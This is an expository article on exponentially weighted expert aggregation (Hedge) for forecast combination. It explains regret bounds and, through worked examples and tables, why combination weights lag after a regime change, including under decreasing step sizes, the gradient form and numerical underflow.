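# Slow switching in exponentially weighted expert aggregation: why combination weights lag after a regime change

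## How exponentially weighted aggregation works

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. For example, a weather service with five models of tomorrow's temperature can publish a weighted average of all five. The exponentially weighted average forecaster (EWA) is a rule for setting the weights. Every source of forecasts starts with the same weight, which then shrinks exponentially with the source's accumulated error. Computer scientists also call the rule Hedge, exponential weights or multiplicative weights. EWA has strong guarantees, but its weights often take a long time to adjust when a different source becomes the best forecaster. This lag follows from the rule's arithmetic, which is simple enough to do by hand.

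The method dates from around 1990. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) let a pool of algorithms vote on a yes-or-no question. When the vote was wrong, they multiplied the weight of each algorithm that had been wrong by a fixed number below one. Earlier versions of their report had already circulated, and Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalised both their algorithm and Bayes's rule to a decision maker who incurs some loss at every step. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) became the standard textbook account.

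Forecasters still use EWA. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) uses it to weight a fixed forecasting model and two correctors of its errors, on data that include next-day electricity load in seven European zones. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2025) applies Hedge to US economic growth. *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part I* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method closely related to EWA that the French weather service, Météo-France, runs every day.

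### Experts, rounds and weights

An expert is any source of forecasts, such as a physical model, a person, or a rule like "tomorrow will be like today". EWA uses only each expert's forecasts and their errors, so an expert can be a black box.

Time runs in rounds. In round t each of N experts issues a forecast x(i,t), where i is the expert's number. The combination takes the weighted average

ŷ(t) = w(1,t)·x(1,t) + … + w(N,t)·x(N,t),

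with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Then the outcome becomes known, and each expert incurs a loss ℓ(i,t), a number that measures how far off its forecast was, such as the squared error. The combined forecast incurs a loss by the same yardstick. The weights change, and the next round begins. (Forecasts several steps ahead spoil this tidy order, because their losses arrive only once the horizon has passed.)

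EWA starts every expert at w(i,1) = 1/N and updates like this:

w(i,t+1) is proportional to w(i,t)·exp(−η·ℓ(i,t)).

"Proportional to" means that after the multiplication we divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again. The positive number η, called the step size or learning rate, sets how strongly a given loss reduces a weight.

There is a second way to write the rule, which skips the intermediate weights. Let L(i,t) be expert i's cumulative loss, the sum of its losses from round 1 to round t. Then

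w(i,t+1) is proportional to exp(−η·L(i,t)).

Unrolling the first formula shows that the two agree. After one round, expert i's weight is proportional to (1/N)·exp(−η·ℓ(i,1)). After two rounds, it is proportional to (1/N)·exp(−η·ℓ(i,1))·exp(−η·ℓ(i,2)), which equals (1/N)·exp(−η·L(i,2)) because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The factor 1/N and the normalizing constants from earlier rounds are the same for every expert, so they cancel when the weights are normalized. The exponents combine into η times the cumulative loss only because η is the same in every round.

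In the cumulative form, the ratio of two experts' weights is exp(−η × the difference between their cumulative losses). If a storm increases every expert's loss by the same amount, the weights don't change.

As η goes to zero, the weights stay equal and EWA becomes a plain average. As η grows without limit, all the weight goes to the expert with the lowest cumulative loss so far, a strategy called Follow the Leader.

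### Four days of rain forecasts

For example, three experts, A, B and C, each give a probability of rain for the next day. The outcome is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, the loss is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and η is 1.

| Day | Outcome | Forecasts (A, B, C) | Losses (A, B, C) | Weights used (A, B, C) | Combined forecast | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.433 |
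| 2 | dry | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.451, 0.302, 0.247 | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| 3 | rain | 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.536, 0.266, 0.197 | 0.641 | 0.359 |
| 4 | dry | 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.619, 0.228, 0.153 | 0.563 | 0.563 |
| 5 | | | | 0.527, 0.237, 0.237 | | |

For the weights on day 2, exp(−0.1) = 0.905, exp(−0.5) = 0.607 and exp(−0.7) = 0.497. Dividing each by their sum, 2.008, gives 0.451, 0.302 and 0.247. For day 3, we can multiply the day-2 weights by exp(−0.2), exp(−0.5) and exp(−0.6) and divide by the new sum. We can also use the cumulative losses 0.3, 1.0 and 1.3 directly, dividing exp(−0.3), exp(−1.0) and exp(−1.3) by their sum. Both methods give 0.536, 0.266 and 0.197.

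On day 4, C forecasts far better than A, with a loss of 0.1 against 0.7. Yet on day 5 A still has more than twice C's weight, because A's total loss over the four days is 1.2 and C's is 2.0. B and C have the same weight because both have a total loss of 2.0, even though B was mediocre every day while C was bad for three days and then very good. EWA uses only each expert's total loss, so the order of the losses doesn't affect the weights.

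### Static regret and what the guarantee covers

No combination rule can promise a small loss in absolute terms, since all the experts might be hopeless. What EWA can promise is a loss not much larger than that of the best expert in the pool. Static regret measures this:

static regret = the forecaster's cumulative loss − the cumulative loss of the single best expert over the whole period.

"Best" here is a judgement in hindsight, which nobody could have made at the start. In the rain example the combination lost 1.74 in all and A, the best expert, lost 1.2, so the static regret is 0.54. (The name is not quite settled. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, use it for a harder comparison, with the best fixed mixture of experts.)

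Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that if losses lie between 0 and 1 and are convex in the forecast, then after T rounds

static regret ≤ ln(N)/η + η·T/8.

If a loss is convex, the loss of an average forecast is never larger than the average of the individual forecasts' losses. Absolute and squared error are both convex. The inequality holds however the outcomes arise, even if an adversary picks them.

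The proof tracks W, the sum of exp(−η × cumulative loss) over all N experts. W starts at N and ends no smaller than the best expert's term, exp(−η·L*), where L* is that expert's cumulative loss. The logarithm of W therefore falls by at most η·L* + ln N. In each round, it falls by at least η times the weighted average of the experts' losses, minus η²/8. The η²/8 term comes from Hoeffding's inequality for quantities between 0 and 1. By convexity, the forecaster's loss is no larger than that weighted average, so over T rounds the logarithm of W falls by at least η times the forecaster's cumulative loss, minus η²·T/8. Combining the two limits and dividing by η gives the bound.

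Each term accounts for the loss from a different unfavorable situation. Two artificial cases isolate these effects, and they are similar to a pair that Hartline (2026) suggests comparing in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*.

Suppose one expert is always right and the other N − 1 lose 1 in every round. Nobody knows at the start which expert is the good one, so most of the weight begins on the others and shrinks at a rate set by the step size η. The combination's total loss is about ln(N)/η when η is small, and a larger η lowers it. This loss grows slowly with the number of experts, since going from 10 to 20 raises ln N only from 2.3 to 3.0. If the starting weights are unequal, ln N becomes ln(1/w), where w is the good expert's starting weight, so the loss is larger when that expert starts with very little weight.

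Suppose two equally good experts take turns losing 1. Equal weights would lose 1/2 per round, the same as either expert on average. EWA instead shifts weight away from the expert that has just lost, which is the one about to be right. Every second round, it therefore puts a weight of about 1/2 + η/4 on the expert that is about to lose. The excess loss averages about η/8 per round, or η·T/8 over T rounds, which is the other term in the bound. This excess comes from reacting to noise, and it grows with the step size.

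The best constant step size balances the two:

η = √(8·ln(N)/T), which gives static regret ≤ √(T·ln(N)/2).

With 10 experts and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.136 and the regret bound is about 34, or 0.034 per round. At this η, one expert must fall about 5 units of loss behind another before its weight drops to half the other's. An expert can lose at most 1 unit per round, so this takes at least several rounds.

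If losses range up to M instead of 1, the step size shrinks by a factor of M and the bound grows by the same factor. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the bound is tight for absolute loss, because no forecaster can guarantee a smaller regret against every possible sequence once the numbers of experts and rounds are large. For losses where exp(−η × loss) is concave in the forecast, the η·T/8 term disappears from the bound, provided η stays below a critical value.

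This guarantee covers the worst case, but Pfitzner and colleagues point out that the atmosphere "does not care about our predictions" and warn that the theoretically best η may be too cautious in practice. Kim and colleagues present their small worst-case losses as measurements from particular runs, not as consequences of the regret bound.

The best η also depends on T, but a service that issues forecasts every day has no final round. Such a service can run EWA in periods of doubling length and restart it from equal weights each time, which multiplies the bound by about 3.4. Letting the step size fall as √(8·ln(N)/t) instead roughly doubles the bound. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that the smaller step √(4·ln(N)/t) reduces the factor to √2.

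When η changes over time, the two forms of the update are no longer equivalent. The cumulative form, for which these guarantees hold, applies the current η to all past losses. The round-by-round form permanently weights each loss by the η of the round in which it occurred. If η falls as 1/√t, a loss from round 1 always counts ten times as much as an equal loss from round 100. This is undesirable if the ranking of the experts is going to change.

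### What counts as a regime change

The guarantee holds without any assumptions about probability, but we need probabilities to define a change in the best expert. Suppose that each expert's loss in a given round has an expected value, which is its average over whatever is random in that round. A regime change is a round after which a different expert has the lowest expected loss. Ballarin and colleagues assume that every expert's expected loss stays constant, so the same expert is best throughout. If that expert is better than the rest by a clear margin, the regret bounds they derive do not grow with the number of rounds.

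The definition is about the ranking of the experts and not about the world they forecast. The two can come apart. A stormy winter may double every model's error and leave the same model on top; the environment has changed a great deal, and the regime has not. Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues (2011), in *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*, describe a whole class of harmless change, in which situations become more or less common but the best forecast in each situation stays what it was. (Harmless, that is, if some expert in the pool makes that best forecast. If one model is good in storms and another in calm weather, a stormier climate can still swap their places.)

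A weather centre can also revise its model while the atmosphere behaves as before, and the new version may immediately outperform the model that had been best. Pfitzner and colleagues cite such revisions as a reason to combine forecasts online, with weights that update at every forecast.

When C beat A on day 4 of the rain example, the cause may have been a regime change or luck, and one round is not enough to tell which.

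Static regret barely reflects slow switching, since it compares the forecaster with one expert held fixed over the whole period. For example, with two experts and 1,000 rounds, one expert might lose 0.2 per round for the first 500 rounds and 0.6 after that, while the other does the opposite. Each would have a cumulative loss of 400. A forecaster that kept them at equal weights throughout would lose at most 400, so its static regret would be zero or less. Switching experts at round 500 would have given a loss of 200.

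## Why the weights lag: the old best expert's accumulated lead

In the example with two experts and 1,000 rounds, expert A is better for the first 500 rounds and expert B for the last 500. At the change, A's cumulative loss is 100 and B's is 300. The gap of 200 then shrinks by 0.4 per round, so it closes only at round 1,000, when the example ends. Until then, EWA gives A the larger weight in every round, whatever the step size. With the step size that minimizes the regret bound, about 0.074, B's weight at round 500 is about three ten-millionths.

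### The lead and the lag

More generally, let A be the best expert before a regime change and B the best expert after it. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of their weights gives

ln(w(A)/w(B)) = η·(L(B) − L(A)).

The left side is the log-odds of A against B. The difference in brackets is A's lead, the amount by which B's cumulative loss exceeds A's. The identity is exact in every round if the experts start with equal weights, and it holds however many other experts are in the pool. (Bayesian model averaging obeys the same identity, with log-likelihoods in place of losses.)

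Suppose A is better by an average of Δ1 per round for n rounds, and B is then better by an average of Δ2 per round. A's lead at the change is n·Δ1. After k more rounds it has shrunk to n·Δ1 − k·Δ2. The weights are equal when the lead is zero, which happens after

k = n·Δ1/Δ2 rounds.

The lag is the time the new best expert needs to erase the old one's accumulated lead. The log-odds between their weights are the lead multiplied by the step size η, so they reach zero when the lead does, whatever the value of η. Even Follow the Leader, the limit of infinite η, takes just as long to change its leader.

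Lee, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts*, use exponential weights to combine a large pretrained forecasting model with a small one that keeps learning. They explain that recent losses count exactly as much as old ones, so the new losses must outweigh the old ones before the weights correct themselves. They say this takes "several" updates, but the formula often gives far more. If the new best expert leads by the same margin per update as the old one did, the lag is as long as the whole history before the change. For example, if a service has run EWA for ten years with one clear favourite, the new best expert needs another ten years to catch up.

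A short run of excellent forecasts therefore has little effect on the weights. If an expert has been worse for a year and is then better for ten days, its daily advantage must be about 36 times its earlier daily disadvantage for it to catch up in that time. Pfitzner and colleagues give this as one reason why their temperature combinations could not quickly move weight to a previously bad expert. Unusual weather lasts for days, but the expert may have fallen behind over several hundred days.

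The lead is a difference in cumulative loss, so it can also come from very few rounds. With squared error, one forecast that is 10 degrees off adds 100 units of loss. An expert that makes this mistake once and then loses 0.5 units less per round than the other expert needs 200 rounds to catch up.

Real losses are noisy, so the formula gives an average lag. Suppose the loss difference between the two experts has a standard deviation of σ per round and is independent from round to round. The lead at the change then has a standard deviation of σ·√n, and the time B takes to eliminate it also varies, so the lag has a standard deviation of about (σ/Δ2)·√(n + lag). With n = 200, both gaps equal to 0.1 and σ = 0.3, the average lag is 200 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 60. In any one run, though, parity comes in the same round for every step size, because it depends only on when the two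 cumulative losses cross.

Chance rarely keeps the best expert's lead small for long. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, assume independent and identically distributed losses, with one expert better than the rest by at least Δ on average. They show that after t rounds, once t is of order ln(N)/Δ², the best expert very probably leads every other by at least Δt/2. They use this lead to prove that a version of EWA has small regret in a stable environment, but the same lead causes the lag once the environment changes.

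### What the step size does change

The step size controls how sharply the weights change around parity. With only two experts, B's weight is 1/(1 + exp(η × A's lead)), an S-shaped curve. It equals 1% when the log-odds in A's favour are ln 99, or about 4.6, and 99% when they are −4.6. Each round after the change moves the log-odds by η·Δ2 on average, so the handover from 1% to 99% takes about

9.2/(η·Δ2) rounds.

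If n = 200 and both gaps equal 0.1, A's lead at the change is 20, and the lag is 200 rounds at any step size. The handover takes about 184 rounds at η = 0.5 and about 18 at η = 5.

| Rounds since the change | A's lead | B's weight, η = 0.5 | B's weight, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.00005 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 10 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 150 | 5 | 0.076 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 190 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.007 |
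| 200 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 210 | −1 | 0.622 | 0.993 |
| 250 | −5 | 0.924 | 1.000 |
| 300 | −10 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

The larger step size magnifies the lead of whichever expert is ahead, so in every row it gives B less weight before parity and more after it. If B's advantage after the change is 0.4 per round instead of 0.1, the lag falls to 50 rounds, and the handover shortens to about 46 rounds at η = 0.5 and about 5 at η = 5.

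A very small step size makes the lag less visible but no shorter. At η = 0.01, A's lead of 20 gives log-odds of only 0.2, so B still has 45% of the weight at the change and takes the next 200 rounds to return to 50%. The combination stays close to a plain average throughout, with little difference between the experts' weights in either regime.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) call the delay the "slow switch phenomenon" in *OneNet*, which combines two neural forecasting models, and illustrate it with an artificial case. One forecaster loses 0 in each of the first 50 rounds and 1 in each of the next 50, and the other does the opposite. They report that the weights don't clearly adapt at η = 0.01, and that at η = 1 they adapt within a few rounds at first but take many rounds to respond to the change. Both observations agree with the formula, which gives a lag of 50 rounds for both step sizes,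 so the weights become equal only at the end of the experiment. At η = 0.01, the first forecaster's weight rises only to 62% before falling back to half. At η = 1, it is above 99% after five rounds and stays there for the first 45 rounds after the change. The second forecaster never has the larger weight at either step size, although it loses nothing in the last 50 rounds.

B's weight stays nearly flat for a long time after the change because it follows an S-shaped curve. Each round changes the weight by roughly η·Δ2·w(B)·(1 − w(B)). With η = 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, that is 0.0125 per round when A and B have equal weight, but only about two millionths just after the change. The log-odds move at the same speed in both places, because evidence against A accumulates at a constant rate from the first round of the new regime. Someone who watches only the weights sees almost no movement for a hundred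 rounds and then a fairly quick switch, and may wrongly conclude that the algorithm began responding late.

Lee and colleagues say that one advantage of exponential weighting is that each update affects the weights less over time. With a constant η, this is true only when one expert pulls away from the others. If two experts stay level, a loss in round 10,000 moves their weights as much as an equal loss in round 10.

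The lag does depend on η when the experts start with unequal weights. If A starts with r times B's weight, the log-odds contain an extra ln(r), and the weights become equal ln(r)/(η·Δ2) rounds later. With r = 10 and Δ2 = 0.1, this adds about 46 rounds at η = 0.5 and fewer than 5 at η = 5.

### More experts and more changes

B can catch up with A and still not have the largest weight. This happens if the 1,000-round example includes a third expert, C, that loses 0.35 in every round. C is never the best expert in either regime, but 300 rounds after the change its cumulative loss falls below A's. When A and B reach parity at round 1,000, each has a cumulative loss of 400 and C has 350, so C has most of the weight. B would overtake C only at about round 1,333. To get the largest weight, a new best expert must make up its deficit against every other expert, and this can take longer against a consistently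 mediocre expert than against the old best one.

Repeated changes can make the lag one-sided. Suppose two experts, A and B, take turns being best for 100 rounds each, starting with A, and the per-round gap between them is always the same size. A's lead rises to 100 times that gap in the first period, falls to zero in the second, and then repeats the cycle. A never falls behind, so B never has more than half the weight, even though B is the better expert half the time. When A becomes best again, the weights are already level, so there is no lag. The lag depends on the lead at the moment of the change, which includes every earlier regime, so the time since the last change is not enough to calculate it.

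### Step sizes that fall over time

If η falls as 1/√t, the effect on the lag depends on which form of the update the forecaster uses.

Mourtada and Gaïffas analyse the cumulative form under the name Decreasing Hedge. The log-odds in round t are η(t) times the lead, so they are still zero exactly when the lead is zero, and the lag does not change. The handover changes because the step size keeps shrinking during it. With η(t) = √(4·ln(N)/t), two experts, n = 200 and gaps of 0.1, B's weight never drops below about 9%, but B needs about 1,250 rounds after the change to reach 99%.

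The same argument covers rules that choose the step size η from the data. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) presents two such rules. AdaHedge lowers η as the forecaster's loss exceeds a benchmark computed from its weights and the experts' losses. FlipFlop alternates between AdaHedge's step size and an infinite one. Both rules compute the weights from cumulative losses over all rounds and use one step size for every expert in a given round. Two experts therefore reach parity in the same round as under plain EWA.

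In the round-by-round form, the lag grows. If η(t) = c/√t, the log-odds are a sum of loss differences, each multiplied by the step size of its own round. The sum of 1/√t over the first m rounds is about 2√m. At the change, the log-odds in A's favour are therefore about 2c·Δ1·√n, and k rounds later B has removed about 2c·Δ2·(√(n + k) − √n). The two amounts are equal when

√(n + k) = √n·(1 + Δ1/Δ2), so k = n·((1 + Δ1/Δ2)² − 1).

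With equal gaps, the lag is 3n instead of n because A built up its lead when the step size was large, and B has to remove it with smaller steps.

The doubling trick, in which the forecaster restarts from equal weights after rounds 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, shortens the lag as a side effect. Each restart deletes every lead. With equal gaps, the lag is never more than about a third of n, because either B makes up the short lead that A has built since the last restart, or the next restart comes first. This table gives the lag in rounds when n = 200 and Δ1 = 0.1:

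| Version of the rule | Δ2 = 0.1 | Δ2 = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant η | 200 | 50 |
| Falling η, applied to the whole cumulative loss | 200 | 50 |
| Each loss keeps its own η, falling as 1/√t | about 560 | about 106 |
| Doubling trick with restarts | 55 | about 18 |

The figure of 560 is somewhat below 3n because the square-root approximation is inexact for short histories.

The second of these rules is an instance of dual averaging, and the third is an instance of mirror descent. *Online Mirror Descent and Dual Averaging* (Fang, Harvey and colleagues, 2020) presents the two methods as versions of one algorithm that differ in a single line. They have the same regret bound when the step size is constant. When the step size decreases over time, dual averaging keeps its guarantee, but mirror descent's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

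In *Scale-Free Online Learning*, Orabona and Pál (2016) construct a regime change in which one expert gains 1 per round for the first third of T rounds and another gains 1 per round for the rest. With a constant step size, the two would reach parity at round 2T/3. If each round's loss is instead weighted by its own step size of 1/√t, the lag formula puts parity at about round 4T/3, after the run has ended. They prove that for T ≥ 120, the second expert's weight never exceeds one fifth and the regret is at least T/6.

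A programmer can easily end up with this version by accident, by starting from the multiplicative update, which is correct for constant η, and then adding a learning rate that falls as 1/√t. This roughly triples the lag if the two gaps are equal, and at least about doubles it if they are not. Fang and colleagues propose mixing a little of the starting weights back in at every round, which keeps every expert's weight large enough to recover.

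### The gradient form

Many applications run EWA on a modified loss. They replace each expert's loss by its linear approximation at the combined forecast, which means multiplying the expert's forecast by the slope of the loss function at ŷ. For squared error, expert i's loss becomes

2·(ŷ − y)·x(i),

where y is the outcome. When the combination was too high, experts with low forecasts gain weight, and when it was too low, experts with high forecasts do. Expert i's own error no longer appears. Pfitzner and colleagues explain why forecasters want this: the regret bound then covers the best fixed mixture of experts and not only the best single one.

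The log-odds of A against B now grow by 2η·(ŷ − y)·(x(B) − x(A)) per round. This increment is proportional to the combination's error, ŷ − y, so A's lead almost stops growing once the combination is accurate.

To see how much this matters, let A always forecast 0 and B always forecast 1. The outcome is 0 for n rounds, so A is exactly right, and then 1. Write p for B's weight, which is also the combined forecast. Each round of the first regime adds 2η·p to the log-odds in A's favour, and p is shrinking. Treating time as continuous, the log-odds z satisfy z + exp(z) = 1 + 2η·n after n rounds, so z is close to ln(2η·n). After the change, each round removes 2η·(1 − p), which is nearly 2η at first. The lag is therefore about

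(ln(2η·n) + 1)/(2η) rounds.

If the first regime lasts n = 200 rounds and η = 0.5, B's weight equals the old best expert's after 6 rounds with the gradient form and after 200 with ordinary EWA using squared error. If the first regime lasts 2,000 rounds, the gradient form takes 9 rounds and ordinary EWA takes 2,000. Unlike in ordinary EWA, a larger step size shortens the lag in the gradient form.

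This case is very favourable, because the outcome equals A's forecast every time. If the outcomes scatter around A's forecast with standard deviation σ, the combination's errors have random sign, and A's lead follows a random walk that typically reaches a size proportional to √n. When σ equals the distance between the two forecasts, the lag after 200 rounds is roughly a dozen rounds, and it grows with √n rather than log n.

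The advantage shrinks much further if the first regime's outcome lies outside the experts' range, on A's side. Suppose the outcome is −0.5 in the first regime and 1 in the second. The combined forecast cannot go below 0, so it is at least 0.5 too high throughout the first regime, and each of those rounds adds at least η to A's log-odds. For n = 200 and η = 0.5, the lag is now 102 rounds, and doubling n roughly doubles it. Ordinary EWA would need 400 rounds, because A's squared error is lower by 2 per round before the change, while B's is lower by only 1 after it.

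If the truth lies strictly between the two forecasts, say at 0.2, the combination settles there with a weight of 0.2 on B, and the log-odds stop growing. The two experts' weights then become equal two rounds after the outcome moves to 1, however long the first regime lasted.

The same three situations arise with real experts, whose forecasts vary. Which one applies depends on whether moving the forecast slightly from A's towards B's would have improved it, worsened it or made no difference on average during the first regime. If it would have worsened it, A's lead grows linearly. Pfitzner and colleagues included experts that are deliberately too cold or too warm, because a weighted average cannot predict a temperature outside the range of its inputs. A wider range also makes linear growth less likely.

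Even so, the gradient form did not remove slow switching in the data of Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2025). In *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, they describe the weights from gradient versions of EWA and three related rules as too slow to move, and they add two explanations. All their step sizes favour experts with low cumulative losses. The three related rules also measure each expert's loss against the weighted average of all the experts' losses, which favours experts whose forecasts are close to the combination's and so stabilizes the weights. These rules give each expert its own step size, so the log-odds identity does not apply to them as it stands, and the lag formula is only a rough guide.

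### When a weight becomes exactly zero

All these calculations assume exact arithmetic. On a computer, the lag can become infinite.

Most software stores numbers in double precision, which turns anything below about exp(−745), or 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, into zero. Textbook descriptions often keep unnormalised weights, multiply them by exp(−η·loss) every round and divide by their sum only when making a forecast. Shalizi and colleagues write the update this way. With η = 0.5 and an average loss of 0.5, such a weight shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.25) per round and reaches zero after about 2,980 rounds. If all the experts perform similarly, their weights reach zero at about the same time, and the next forecast is zero divided by zero, which the program returns as an invalid number that someone notices.

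The worse failure occurs when only B's weight reaches zero. The combination carries on with the other experts, but B can never return, because zero times any factor is zero. Normalizing the weights after every round prevents them from all vanishing together, but B's weight still becomes zero once η times A's lead exceeds about 745. With η = 5 and a gap of 0.1, this takes 1,490 rounds. In single precision, which many machine-learning programs use, the limit is about exp(−104), and the same experts reach it after 208 rounds. In the example with n = 200, B would avoid this by only eight rounds. The failure is hard to notice because a zero weight looks just like a lagging one until the round in which B's weight should have matched A's.

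The remedy for underflow is to store the cumulative losses, or the logarithms of the weights, and recompute the weights in each round. The AdaHedge code published by de Rooij and colleagues subtracts the smallest cumulative loss from all the cumulative losses before taking exponentials, so the leading expert's unnormalised weight is exactly 1 and the sum of the weights cannot be zero. Other weights may still round to zero, but this does no harm because the next round's weights are computed from the stored losses.

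## Why neither a small nor a large step size removes the lag

The step size η cannot make the experts' weights equal any sooner, and after a single regime change, a very small η and a very large η lead to nearly the same total loss. With a very small η, the expert that will be best next keeps almost half the weight throughout. This advantage is almost exactly canceled by that of a very large η, which lets the forecaster gain the most from the expert that is best now.

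### The cost of one switch

Suppose expert A's loss is lower than expert B's by Δ in each of the first n rounds, and B's loss is lower than A's by Δ in each of the next n. Let the forecaster's loss be the weighted average of the two experts' losses. We measure its excess over the loss of the best sequence, which uses A for the first n rounds and B for the next n. In each round, the excess is Δ times the weight on the worse expert.

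Before the change, B is the wrong expert. When A's lead is j·Δ, B's weight is 1/(1 + exp(ηΔj)). After the change, A is the wrong expert, and at the same lead its weight is 1/(1 + exp(−ηΔj)). These two weights add up to 1. The lead passes through each value from Δ to (n − 1)·Δ once on the way up and once on the way down, so these n − 1 pairs of rounds contribute (n − 1)·Δ, whatever η is. Two rounds remain. In round 1 the weights are equal, which adds Δ/2. In the first round after the change the lead is n·Δ, which adds Δ·s, where s is A's weight at that moment. Therefore

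excess loss = Δ·(n − 1/2 + s), with s = 1/(1 + exp(−ηΔn)).

Since s lies between 1/2 and 1, the excess lies between Δ·n and Δ·(n + 1/2) for every step size. The choice of η can change the total by at most half of one round's gap. It does change when the loss occurs, as this table shows for n = 100 and Δ = 0.1:

| Step size η | Excess before the change | Excess after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
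| 0 (equal weights) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.88 | 5.13 | 10.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.81 | 6.21 | 10.02 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 9.33 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9.95 | 10.05 |
| Infinite (Follow the Leader) | 0.05 | 10.00 | 10.05 |

At η = 0, the weights stay equal and the forecaster loses half the gap in each of the 200 rounds. At η = 10, it loses almost nothing in each of the first 100 rounds and almost the full gap in each of the next 100. An evaluation on only the first 100 rounds would therefore strongly favor η = 10, while one on only the last 100 would favor η = 0.

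The identity is exact when the loss is linear between the two forecasts, as with absolute error when both forecasts are too high. For other convex losses it gives an upper limit, because the combined forecast's loss can be lower than the weighted average of the experts' losses. With squared error, it is lower by w·(1 − w)·(x(A) − x(B))², where w is A's weight. This reduction is largest at equal weights, so small step sizes benefit from it in every round and large ones mainly when the weights are nearly equal. A small η can therefore give a lower loss under squared error, but this is because the experts' errors partly cancel, not because the weights shift to the better expert sooner.

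### The guarantee holds throughout

Over the 200 rounds, A and B have the same cumulative loss, and each exceeds the sequence "A then B" by Δ·n. Subtracting this from the forecaster's excess gives

static regret = Δ·(s − 1/2), which is at most Δ/2.

With Δ = 0.1, the static regret is at most 0.05, far below the worst-case bound of 8.3 for two experts and 200 rounds at the best step size. The forecaster therefore performs almost perfectly by this measure, but a single well-timed switch would have reduced its loss by 10 units, and this difference grows in proportion to n.

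The guarantee still holds, because it bounds the loss only relative to one fixed expert. According to *Adaptive Regret for Control of Time-Varying Dynamics* (2020), even the best fixed decision in hindsight can be poor when the loss function changes halfway. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) gives an example in which the learner picks a number between 0 and 1, and its loss equals that number for T/2 rounds and minus that number afterwards. Always picking 0 gives zero static regret, although picking 1 in the second half would have lowered the total loss by T/2.

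For this reason, Jun, Orabona and Wright (2017), in *Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting*, call static regret unsuitable when the environment changes. One replacement is adaptive regret, which *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning Achieves Uniform Discounted Regret* (2026) credits to Hazan and Seshadhri in 2007 and defines as the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds. In the example, B is the best expert on the stretch after the change. The table's third column gives the forecaster's regret against B, which is at least Δ·n/2 for every η. Algorithms designed for adaptive regret keep the regret on a stretch of τ rounds to roughly √τ, apart from logarithmic factors.

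Another replacement, tracking regret, compares the forecaster with a changing sequence of experts. It is not interchangeable with interval regret. In *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) construct cases in which an algorithm has optimal regret on every interval but not against a changing comparator.

### Longer, shorter and repeated regimes

Equal regimes are the case in which the step size matters least. Let the second regime last m rounds instead of n. The same pairing of rounds works for the leads that occur in both regimes, and the unpaired rounds add a term that depends on η. This table gives the total excess for n = 100 and Δ = 0.1:

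| Length of the second regime | η = 0 | η = 1 | η infinite | Best single expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 rounds | 6.25 | 3.22 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| 100 rounds | 10.00 | 10.05 | 10.05 | 10.00 |
| 400 rounds | 25.00 | 10.77 | 10.10 | 10.00 |

A large step size now helps, since one expert is better for most of the run and equal weights lose half the gap in every round. But no constant step size gets the excess below Δ times the length of the shorter regime. Once η is large enough for the weights to settle, the excess is about that lower bound plus ln(2)/η, the usual excess loss from identifying the better of two experts.

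If A is better by Δ1 per round for n rounds and B is then better by Δ2 per round, the lag is n·Δ1/Δ2 rounds. A forecaster with a large step size loses Δ2 relative to B in each of those rounds, for a total of n·Δ1, which is A's lead at the change. This total doesn't depend on Δ2, because a smaller Δ2 lengthens the lag in the same proportion as it reduces the loss per round.

Now let the regimes alternate for ever, with n rounds each and equal gaps. The lead returns to zero after every 2n rounds, so each cycle repeats the original calculation exactly. The average excess per round is

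Δ/2 + Δ·(s − 1/2)/(2n),

which lies between Δ/2 and Δ/2 + Δ/(4n). Equal weights and Follow the Leader both lose half the gap per round, as would a forecaster who picked one expert and never looked at the data again. With n = 100 and Δ = 0.1, ten cycles give an excess of at least 100 over the best sequence of experts and a static regret of at most 0.5.

### Arbitrary losses

So far the gap has been the same in every round, and real losses are noisier. A weaker statement survives for any sequence of losses at all. It uses a quantity that de Rooij and colleagues call the mix loss:

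m(t) = −(1/η)·ln( w(1,t)·exp(−η·ℓ(1,t)) + … + w(N,t)·exp(−η·ℓ(N,t)) ).

By Jensen's inequality, the weighted average of the experts' losses is at least the mix loss. With a constant step size η, the mix losses sum over time to −(1/η) times the logarithm of the average of exp(−η·L(i)), where L(i) is expert i's cumulative loss. This sum is at least the best expert's cumulative loss. So the cumulative weighted-average loss of EWA with a constant step size can't beat the best single expert, for any data and any η.

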